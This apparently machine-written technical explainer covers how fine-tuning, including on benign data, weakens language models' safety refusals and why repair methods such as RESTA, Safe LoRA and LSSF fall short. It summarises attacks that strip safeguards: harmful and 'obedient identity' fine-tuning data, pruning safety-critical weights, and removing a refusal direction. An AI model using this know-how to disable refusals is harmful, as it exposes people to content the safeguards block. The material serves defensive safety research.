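# Why safety alignment methods fall short when fine-tuning changes many parameters at once

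## What fine-tuning changes in a model and how the loss of safety is measured

Safety alignment is the training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests and answer other requests acceptably. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which companies and private users use to adapt a finished model to their own tasks, such as tutoring or answering customers. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Many proposed repairs assume that safety sits in a small part of the model that researchers could find and then protect or restore. That assumption is hard to rely on because fine-tuning usually changes a very large number of weights at once.

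### What alignment adds and what fine-tuning does

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably help users or refuse harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Developers then train it to do both, mostly in two ways. In instruction tuning, the model learns from sample requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Both methods adjust the weights that already hold the model's knowledge and fluency, and no separate weights are reserved for safety.

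Fine-tuning starts from these aligned weights and moves them again. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the change Δθ in the weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) in the i-th example, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the response the trainer wants. A small sum means that the model assigns the wanted responses high probability. The formula contains no term for refusing harmful requests, so unless some of the examples are refusals, training does nothing to preserve that behaviour. Whether it survives then depends on how the task changes the weights.

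Most of the weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that transform the signal as it passes through each layer of the model. The parameter update for one such matrix, written ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the matrix before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning lets every entry change freely. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation: freeze the original matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to W. The update is then

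ΔW = BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, one can permanently add BA to W and run the model at its original speed.

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank of 8. Full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues put the trainable share as low as 0.01%.

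LoRA trains few numbers, but it can change every weight in the matrix it adapts. An adapter with 65,536 trained numbers can shift all 16.8 million entries of a matrix. For a small example, let B be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 4). Their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), so adding it to a matrix changes every entry. The low rank restricts the pattern of these changes, so the second row has to be a multiple of the first.

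### The geometry of an update

Much of the research on lost safety uses geometric terms, which are simple to understand with two or three weights. An update is a list of numbers, one for the change in each weight. If the first weight rises by 3 and the second by 4, the update is (3, 4) and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

An update's **direction** is the proportion in which it changes the weights, regardless of the size of the change, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction. The **cosine** between two updates measures how closely their directions agree. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so the directions are nearly the same. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, so neither update has any component in the other's direction. Updates in exactly opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

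A **subspace** is the set of all changes that can be made by combining some chosen directions. In a model with three weights, for example, the changes that leave the third weight alone form a subspace, which is a plane. **Projection** onto a subspace keeps the part of an update that lies in it and drops the rest. Projecting the update (3, 4, 12) onto that plane leaves (3, 4, 0). The length falls from 13 to 5, so this projection discards most of the update, including whatever the model had learned through the third weight. In real models, each chosen direction usually combines very many weights.

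**Singular value decomposition** splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by their strengths, which are called singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) splits into a piece with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), of strength 3, and a piece with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), of strength 1. The first piece alone is the closest rank-one approximation to the original matrix. Researchers use the decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of a matrix.

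Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, tested whether the two kinds of fine-tuning change a model in the same way. They decomposed weight matrices before and after training and took cosines between the old and new directions. Full fine-tuning changed the strongest directions only slightly, while LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones, which the team named intruder dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but not at rank 2,048. LoRA generally disturbed the model's earlier abilities less than full fine-tuning did, but it disturbed them more with some choices of learning rate (the size of each training step) and adapter scale. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) likewise cites evidence that LoRA's results depend more on the learning rate than those of full fine-tuning. Training few parameters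 therefore doesn't guarantee a mild change, and a repair that works on LoRA updates may have to correct a differently structured change after full fine-tuning.

### The discovery of 2023

Research on this problem starts from experiments that Qi and colleagues published in October 2023. They used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo and applied full fine-tuning to Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both models were already aligned. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5.

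The team tested three kinds of fine-tuning data. The harmful data paired harmful instructions with responses that complied. The identity-shifting data consisted of ten handwritten examples that trained the model to take on the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. None contained toxic content, and none were flagged by the moderation tools that the team tried. The benign data came from public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers.

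| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Each row uses the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt alone can't explain the rise. Ten harmful examples were enough to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%, and the attack cost less than 20 cents. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five training steps and raised its rate to 50.0%.

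The benign rows show a smaller loss of safety, but they matter most here because these users intend no harm and have no reason to expect any. On Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally made the loss of safety worse. These 2023 results suggest that part of the loss came from how people trained, separately from the data they used.

The effect also appears in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The difference may not be due to LoRA alone, because the LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size. Full fine-tuning also cut the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,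 from 68.6% to 55.0%, so those settings damaged the model's general performance as well as its refusals.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the loss of safety during fine-tuning. They trained one copy of a model on preferences for safe responses and another on harmful responses, and used the two resulting weight changes to define a safety direction and a danger direction. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data with LoRA and projected its accumulated weight change onto both directions as training progressed. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the projection onto the danger direction rose steadily while the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero. An automated safety score fell from about 5 to below 1, mostly late in training, after much of the drift had built up. These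 trends don't prove that movement along the danger direction caused the loss of safety, but the team showed separately that pushing the weights in that direction makes the model less safe.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of harmful responses to unsafe prompts fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after LoRA training on school mathematics. The model's initial rate was high, so it had a lot of room to improve.

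### Measuring safety and usefulness

The usual measure of lost safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. If a model answers 30 of 200 harmful prompts, its ASR is 15%. A lower ASR means a safer model. A judge, usually another language model or a trained classifier, decides whether each response counts as a success, and the criteria vary. Some judges check only for refusal phrases, while others assess whether the text could do harm. A harmless joke in reply to a harmful request would count as a successful attack only under the first test. Many judges assign a harmfulness score, such as the 1 to 5 scale used by Qi and colleagues, and the researchers choose the cutoff for a successful attack.

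Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They attacked two Llama models with harmful requests, kept the 1,040 responses fixed and changed only the judge. On one set of 1-to-5 scores, the ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes, but 1.3% when only 5s counted, the threshold Qi and colleagues had used. One judge rated Llama-3 clearly more vulnerable than Llama-2 and another rated it slightly less vulnerable, while a human annotator found little difference. All eight judges agreed that a second, much stronger attack succeeded far more often than the first. Changing the judge therefore won't eliminate a jump from 6% to 75%, but it could eliminate a gap of three points between two repair methods.

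Fine-tuning can also make safety measurements misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested replied to safety prompts with a single letter, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The measured loss of safety therefore included replies from models that had lost the ability to answer at all.

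Utility is performance on the task the model was fine-tuned for, for instance the percentage of mathematics problems it solves. Some studies instead report general benchmarks such as MMLU, which measure whether the model kept its old abilities rather than whether it gained the new one. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. It must be measured separately because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of 0%. The XSTest benchmark tests for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and also includes 200 unsafe prompts.

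### Suboptimal trade-offs

Since a repair can buy safety with usefulness, neither number means much alone. Suppose that three invented methods repair the same fine-tuned model:

| Method | Task accuracy (higher is better) | ASR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% |
| B | 74% | 15% |
| C | 70% | 4% |

Method A beats method B on both safety and utility. B is therefore a suboptimal trade-off, meaning that another available method or setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The choice between A and C depends on how much accuracy the user will give up for safety. A hospital might accept C's lower accuracy where a games company wouldn't. Which methods are suboptimal also depends on the settings the researchers tried. If a stronger setting of A reached 72% accuracy with an ASR of 3%, C would become suboptimal too.

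Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared plain LoRA with SafeLoRA, a repair that projects LoRA updates onto directions computed from an aligned model and its unaligned predecessor. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, plain LoRA reached 77.7% accuracy with 5.7% harmful responses, while the safest SafeLoRA version reached 67.8% accuracy with 6.6% harmful responses. SafeLoRA lost about ten points of accuracy with no measured gain in safety. The difference in harmful responses was about 16 out of 1,840, too few to show that either method was safer. When they trained the same model on school mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA version did better than plain LoRA on both measures, with 81.6% accuracy and 5.9% harmful responses against 76.8% and 7.0%.

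Subtracting the whole fine-tuning update, ΔW, restores the original model and all its refusals, but it also removes everything the model learned from the new task. Any better method has to remove or counteract only part of the update, or add something that restores the refusals with little harm to task performance. That would be easy if safety depended on only a few weights that the task doesn't need, and the problem would be less pressing if a little extra training could restore safety. The question is whether safety can be restored without undoing what the model learned when an update changes many weights at once.

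## 2024: locating safety in the weights and repairing it along one fixed direction

In 2024, a common explanation for why refusals were fragile was that safety takes up very little of a model, so even a short round of fine-tuning can disturb it. Most early repairs depend on some version of this idea, in which the small part may be a set of weights, a direction in weight space or a subspace.

### The search for safety-critical weights

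The most detailed evidence came from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The Princeton University team looked for weights in Meta's Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests and for little else. They used two sets of examples: harmful instructions paired with the model's own refusals, and ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers.

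On each set, they estimated how much the model's loss L would change if they set a given weight to zero. The loss is the −log p of the fine-tuning formula. The score of the weight in row i and column j of a matrix is

I(Wᵢⱼ) = average over the examples of |Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

where ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. A weight of 0.5 with a rate of 0.2 scores 0.1. The team then took the weights with the highest scores on the refusals and struck out those that also scored high on the ordinary answers. The cutoffs that worked best were around the top 5% on each list. They called the surviving weights safety-critical neurons, although "neuron" more often means a unit with many weights.

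They also searched for directions instead of single weights. They recorded what each layer put out while the model produced refusals, and used singular value decomposition to find the output directions that accounted for most of it. They did the same for ordinary answers. Let Πˢ be the projection onto the main directions for refusals and Πᵘ the projection onto the main directions for ordinary answers. The part of the matrix W that serves refusals alone is then

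ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

where I is the identity, which leaves everything as it is. Reading from the right, Πˢ keeps the part of W that matters for refusals, and I − Πᵘ drops whatever lies in the directions that ordinary answers use. The team subtracted this ΔW from W and tested what remained. They called the directions ranks, because each one adds one to the rank of the matrix.

Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the ASR on 100 harmful instructions to nearly 100%, both in ordinary use and under two kinds of deliberate attack. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. That could still be a considerable loss, because three of the benchmarks offer two possible answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A fall from 58% to 50% would erase about two-fifths of the model's lead over guessing. The team also tried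 removing directions instead of individual weights. They removed the six most important directions for refusals, minus their overlap with the top 96 directions for ordinary answers. The ASR in ordinary use rose to 71%, while accuracy stayed at 58%. All the successful removals of this kind affected fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix, or about 2.5%.

Excluding the overlap was essential. When the team removed the weights with the highest safety scores without excluding it, accuracy fell to about 35%, and removing only the most important direction for refusals cut it to 38%. Both are close to guessing. A direction is **sensitive** if a small weight change along it alters safety a lot, and **safety-specific** if the change alters little else. The most sensitive directions in Llama-2 were not safety-specific, because the model also needed them to produce sensible text. When the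 same weights or directions carry both safety and usefulness, this is called **entanglement**. The overlap was smaller in the layers that process each token separately than in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

### Freezing the safety-critical weights

If fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing the safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should prevent the damage. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores, fine-tuning the rest on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, and measuring the attack success rate (ASR).

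| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only against the lightest fine-tuning. After 100 examples, a model with two-thirds of its weights frozen still answered 89% of the harmful prompts. The rates are high partly because the judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer, and they can't be compared directly with the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured for the same model. But the same judge scored every cell in the table, so the rows can be compared with each other.

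The team's explanation was that fine-tuning can open new routes around the original safety mechanism. They did not trace such a route, but the result makes sense without one. Removing a part shows that the original model needs it to refuse, but doesn't show that keeping that part intact is enough to make the model refuse however the rest of it changes.

The same research that gave the best evidence for a small safety region also gave early evidence against freezing that region as a defense. It covered only two sizes of one model family, and the freezing test was limited to individual weights because the team had no easy way to freeze directions. Later researchers cited the 3% figure far more readily as a reason to look for a compact repair.

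Two other findings from 2024 encouraged efforts to locate safety in the weights and repair it along a fixed direction. ShengYun Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin" around aligned models. When they added random changes to the weights, safety stayed near its original level up to a certain distance and then dropped abruptly. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in 13 open chat models by comparing activations, the numbers passing through a model as it reads a prompt, for harmful and harmless requests. Deleting this one direction from the activations made the models stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

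Neither finding shows that fine-tuning damages safety along a single direction in the weights. The basin result concerns random weight changes, and the changes made by fine-tuning are far from random. The refusal direction is in the activations, and many different weight changes could weaken it.

### Moving back toward the original weights

The simplest **post-hoc repair**, meaning a repair made after fine-tuning has finished, is to go part of the way back. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, mixed the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

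θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_aligned + λ θ_tuned

Setting λ = 0 gives the original aligned model, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Since θ_tuned is θ_aligned plus the update Δθ, the formula equals θ_aligned + λΔθ, so interpolation shrinks every part of the update by the same factor.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and alignment raised the first by 2 and left the second alone, so the alignment vector is (2, 0). Fine-tuning then changed the weights by (−1, 3). The change to the first weight undid half of what alignment had added, and the change to the second taught the model its new task. The ideal repair would leave an update of (0, 3). Interpolation with λ = 0.5 leaves (−0.5, 1.5), which halves both the damage and the task learning.

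Behaviour doesn't have to change in proportion to the weights. If the model regains its refusals early as its weights move back towards the aligned model's, and loses its task skills late, some value of λ will preserve most of both. Farn and colleagues claimed that this is what usually happens. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models, from the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families, on reasoning, medical dialogue, programming and the use of software tools. They tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the value with the best task performance on held-out data. According to their results, merging often brought the ASR close to the aligned model's level while task performance held steady or improved. It also recovered much of the ability to follow detailed instructions, which fine-tuning had damaged.

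Merging left models safer than dropout or weight decay, two general regularization methods, did. The team didn't compare it with repairs designed for safety, and all their training data was harmless. If a user trained on harmful examples, one would want to discard the resulting update, but merging would only shrink it.

Interpolation doesn't require knowing where safety is located in the weights. It uses the direction of the fine-tuning update itself, which differs for each model, and so can't separate the damage to safety from what the model learned. The other repairs in this family try to separate them by using outside information about which direction in the weights corresponds to safety.

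### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed one of the first, under the name RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic). Task arithmetic treats the difference between two versions of a model as a vector that one can add to other models to strengthen a skill, or subtract to weaken it. A **safety vector** is such a difference between a safer and a less safe version of a model:

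δ_safe = θ_safer − θ_less safe

The team trained the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions and a fine-tuned model's unsafe answers to them, then subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones. They argued that this training damages safety but leaves most other abilities intact, so the difference mainly represents safety. They decided against using the more obvious pair, a chat model and its base model, because those two differ in helpfulness as well as safety.

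The method assumes that fine-tuning adds a useful change, δ_task, and takes away some multiple c of the safety vector:

θ_tuned = θ_aligned + δ_task − c δ_safe

The repair adds a multiple γ back:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γ δ_safe = θ_aligned + δ_task − (c − γ) δ_safe

If γ equals c, the damage cancels exactly. In the two-weight model, c is 0.5, because the first weight lost half of the alignment vector. Adding half the vector turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3), which is the ideal repair. But nobody knows c for a real model, and it may vary between models. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

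The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on five datasets (general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and mathematics) and used one safety vector for all the LoRA models and another for all the fully fine-tuned ones. On their own benchmark of 550 harmful questions, the repair lowered the average share of harmful responses from 33.6% to 13.2% after LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.7% after full fine-tuning, compared with 2.2% for the original model. These results may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the 100 questions used to create the safety vectors came from the same benchmark. On a separate set of 196 harmful questions, the average fell from 18.2% to 5.9% after LoRA and from 10.6% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The original model's share on that set was also 1.5%.

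To reduce how much of the update worked against the safety vector, the team also tried a variant that first sets a random 30% of the update's entries to zero and divides the rest by 0.7. The division keeps the expected total change the same. The variant helped slightly after LoRA and made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

The repair reportedly lowered task scores only slightly, by an average of 2.41% of their value for LoRA models and 0.47% for fully fine-tuned models. The largest drop among the LoRA models was in programming, from 15.9% to 14.6% of problems solved, or two fewer problems out of 164. Accuracy on school mathematics didn't change.

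Results varied widely between models, though. With the same vector at the same strength, the Hindi LoRA model ended with 6.2% harmful responses and the programming model with 20.9%, almost ten times the original rate. Part of the gap may be because some models need a larger γ, the strength at which the vector is added. When the team raised γ toward 1 for the Chinese model, its safety rose to about the level of the original Llama-2, with little change in task performance. The direction therefore worked for that model, but adding half the vector was not enough. The published averages don't show whether the programming model needed a larger γ or a different direction.

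### Projecting the update: Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of difference as RESTA, but removes part of the update instead of adding to it. It works on one weight matrix at a time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues later compared this repair with plain LoRA, with mixed results.

1. Subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one. The result is the alignment matrix, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. By default the two are the published chat and base models, so the user doesn't have to train anything.
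2. Build a matrix that projects onto the directions in V: Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and the exponent −1 means the inverse.
3. Compute the projected update, ĈΔW, and its cosine with the original update ΔW.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise leave the update alone.

The team reasoned that an update far from the alignment matrix is probably the one that harms safety. The threshold limits how much of the fine-tuning is lost, because most matrices keep their full updates.

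The two-weight model shows a problem with this reasoning. With the weights as one column, V is (2, 0), and exact projection of the update (−1, 3) gives (−1, 0). This discards the rise of 3 in the second weight, which was the task learning, and keeps the fall of 1 in the first, which opposed alignment. The cosine between (−1, 3) and (−1, 0) is 1/√10, or about 0.32. This is below 0.35, a threshold the team used in practice, so Safe LoRA would replace the update with its projection.

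The test in step 3 also ignores the sign of the update. An update of (−3, 1) undoes all of the alignment change and goes beyond it, yet its cosine with its projection (−3, 0) is about 0.95, so Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged. The same holds for real weight matrices, where ΔW and −ΔW always get the same score. The score measures how much of an update lies in the alignment directions, whether it moves with or against them.

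How, then, did the method produce good results? Part of the answer may lie in a shortcut. Computing the inverse took about 2.2 seconds per matrix, so the team mostly used a faster formula that took less than a hundredth of a second:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the length of V, treated as one long list of numbers. They described it as an approximation, but it does something different. In the two-weight model it turns (−1, 3) into (−2, 0), so it doubles the part that opposes alignment. In a large matrix it is more likely to shrink the update. C multiplies the update by a different factor along each of its directions, and these factors add up to ‖V‖. With 4,096 directions, the average factor is ‖V‖ divided by 4,096. Unless alignment moved the matrix a very long way, most of the update will almost vanish.

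The exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, also has a problem. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, and if a square V has an inverse, the formula gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If V has no inverse, neither does VᵀV, so the formula can't be computed. Yet they reported an average harmfulness score of 1.18 out of 5 with the exact version, against 4.66 without any repair, so the matrix they computed can't have been the identity. Rounding errors in the inverse are one possible reason.

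These are the team's main results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. MT-Bench is a general conversation test that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Fine-tuning data | Utility, LoRA → Safe LoRA | ASR, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | MT-Bench 4.54 → 6.34 | 95.8% → 3.0% |
| Dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | ROUGE-1 50.7% → 49.8% | 45.5% → 8.8% |
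| Dialogue summaries only | ROUGE-1 49.6% → 51.0% | 9.7% → 3.9% |
| Alpaca | MT-Bench 5.06 → 5.62 | 86.7% → 6.7% |

The first row is the weakest evidence of repair, although its results look the most impressive. For this dataset, the team projected every adapted matrix and got back almost the original model, which had an MT-Bench score of 6.31 and an ASR of 3.0%. The numbers would be the same if the projection had simply erased the fine-tuning. That is fine when all the training data is harmful, but it doesn't show that the method can remove harmful changes while keeping useful learning.

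The dialogue rows are a better test because the original model scored only 34% on that task, so it had room to improve. Safe LoRA kept almost all of the gain while projecting just seven of the 64 adapted matrices, about 11%. Projecting more matrices lowered utility. This suggests that much of the safety damage was in a few matrices that contributed little to the task, at least for this model and dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its matrices, and its ROUGE-1 score after training on the harmless dialogues alone fell from 49.0% to 47.6%.

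A much simpler remedy, mixing ten examples of safe responses into the training data, came close to Safe LoRA in the mixed dialogue test. It gave Llama-2 an ASR of 10.3% and a ROUGE-1 score of 50.2%, and on Llama-3 its ASR was lower than Safe LoRA's, 8.5% against 10.3%. It failed on the 50,000 examples of Alpaca, with an ASR of 80%, though ten examples may have been too few for such a large dataset. The ASR counted every reply without a refusal keyword as a success, which is how plain LoRA on Alpaca could have an ASR of 86.7% while GPT-4 rated the average reply only 2.25 out of 5 for harmfulness.

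The choice of V is another weakness. By default, Safe LoRA uses the difference between a chat model and its base, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had rejected. That difference contains everything the model learned about conversation as well as refusal. To check whether this matters, Hsu and colleagues built V from a model fine-tuned on harmful examples instead, and the results were nearly the same. But they ran that check on updates from purely harmful data, where removing almost anything helps.

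### Cleaning the safety vector: LSSF

The idea of a fixed safety direction was still producing new methods in 2026. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, accepted the logic of RESTA but argued that its safety vector is contaminated. LSSF stands for low-rank safety subspace fusion. It divides the update from fine-tuning into three parts:

Δθ = τ_task − τ_safe + τ_redundant

The first part is the learning that the user wants, the second is the loss of safety, and the third is drift that affects neither. The aim is to cancel the second part and leave the other two unchanged.

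The equation describes the goal but not how to find the parts. It has one known quantity and three unknowns, so many different splits fit the same update. In the two-weight update (−1, 3), for example, the whole rise of 3 could be task learning, or 2 could be task learning and 1 redundant drift. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the safety part using information from outside the update, in four steps.

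First they fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful questions and answers and subtract, which yields a safety vector δ_safe much as in RESTA. Then they feed 128 harmful requests to the aligned model, collect its refusals and record the outputs of each layer. Singular value decomposition of these outputs gives the main directions for refusals, by a method adapted from Wei and colleagues. In the third step they decide how many directions to keep. Each direction i has a share of the total, pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ², where σᵢ is its singular value, and contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to a sum called the entropy. They keep the strongest directions until these account for more than a set fraction η of the entropy. If the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, each direction happens to contribute a third of the entropy, so with η = 0.5 the method keeps two. Finally they project the safety vector onto the chosen directions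 and add it to the fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α P δ_safe

P is the projection, in which the strongest directions can get extra weight, and α sets the overall strength.

Safe LoRA projects the fine-tuning update, which can delete task learning, while LSSF projects the safety vector and leaves the update intact. Suppose the estimated safety vector in the two-weight model is (2, −1), where the −1 is an unwanted side effect of training on harmful answers. Adding half of it to (−1, 3) gives (0, 2.5), which restores safety but loses some of the task learning. If the projection keeps only the first weight, the safety vector becomes (2, 0) and the repair gives (0, 3).

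The best evidence that such contamination exists comes from a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any downstream task. The team trained the model to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 87% to 98%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.7% to 35.0%. When the team added only the projected part of that change to the original model, the refusal rate was also 98% and the instruction-following score was 81.9%. In this case, projection separated most of the safety gain from most of the side effects.

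The team reported the following results for repairing the same Llama model after fine-tuning it on data that included harmful examples. Refusal rates are for harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, so higher is safer.

| Task and type of fine-tuning | Measure | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, LoRA | Accuracy | 86% | 69% | 85% |
| | Refusal rate | 4% | 51% | 100% |
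| Question topics, LoRA | Accuracy | 63% | 25% | 64% |
| | Refusal rate | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Medical answers, full | BLEU (text overlap) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| | Refusal rate | 11% | 91% | 99% |

If these figures hold up, LSSF loses almost no task performance. The RESTA paper reported an average loss of 2.41% in task scores after LoRA, but here RESTA lowered accuracy on question topics by 38 percentage points and still left the model unsafe. It did far better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the news model kept 92% accuracy and refused 99% of the harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues tested RESTA as a comparison for their own method, so they may not have found its best settings. Even so, its safety vector is a poor candidate for a universal repair because the results varied so much between models.

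The safety scores came from Llama Guard 3. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this classifier marking meaningless one-letter replies as unsafe, and models trained to output topic labels might produce similar replies. Some of the very low refusal rates without repair could therefore reflect meaningless answers rather than dangerous ones.

Zhou and colleagues concluded more broadly that models have a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general abilities. Their results support this only indirectly. A successful repair shows that the added vector helped, which could happen even if the subspace were neither stable nor unique. The method also doesn't check that the directions it picks are isolated from general abilities. Wei and colleagues had found that the main directions for refusals also carry general abilities, and had to project the overlap away.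 LSSF keeps those main directions without removing the overlap. Adding a small change along a shared direction disrupts the model much less than deleting the direction, which may be why benchmark scores barely changed.

### What the repairs have in common

RESTA, Safe LoRA and LSSF all prepare their safety information before anyone has seen the fine-tuned model. RESTA computes one vector for each type of fine-tuning, Safe LoRA one matrix for each layer, and LSSF one vector and one set of directions for each aligned model. A company that hosts thousands of customers' models could do this work once and apply the result to each model in seconds. All three methods allow this reuse because they assume that one correction, estimated once, fits every fine-tuned model.

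A second two-weight model shows how the assumption can fail. The alignment vector is still (2, 0), but this time fine-tuning changed the weights by (1, 3). The task required the increase of 1 in the first weight and an increase of 2 in the second. The remaining increase of 1 in the second weight weakened the model's refusals. Measured against the alignment vector, the model looks safer than it did before fine-tuning, because its first weight moved in the same direction as alignment.

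The ideal repair would leave (1, 2), so the second model needs a correction of (0, −1), while the first needed (1, 0). The cosine between these corrections is 0, so they are perpendicular. Adding k times the alignment vector to the second model gives (1 + 2k, 3), which leaves the second weight at 3 for any k. Exact projection gives (1, 0), which removes the damage but also the 2 units of task learning in the second weight. Interpolation can reduce the damage, but it also removes some learning from both weights.

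Something like this second model would explain why Llama-2 lost its refusals in the freezing test even though the weights that had mattered most for them were frozen. It would also fit RESTA's uneven results, although adding too much or too little of the correction could explain some of those. A real model has billions of weights rather than two, so fine-tuning can damage safety in far more directions that a correction prepared in advance would not repair.

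The assumption combines two claims, either of which can be false while the other is true. One is that fine-tuning on different tasks damages safety in the same directions. If it doesn't, a fixed correction will miss some of the damage, as it did in the second model. The other is that those directions matter little for the model's other abilities. If they do matter, even a correction in the right direction will make the model somewhat less useful.

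## 2024 to 2025: choosing which layers, neurons or parameters to restore

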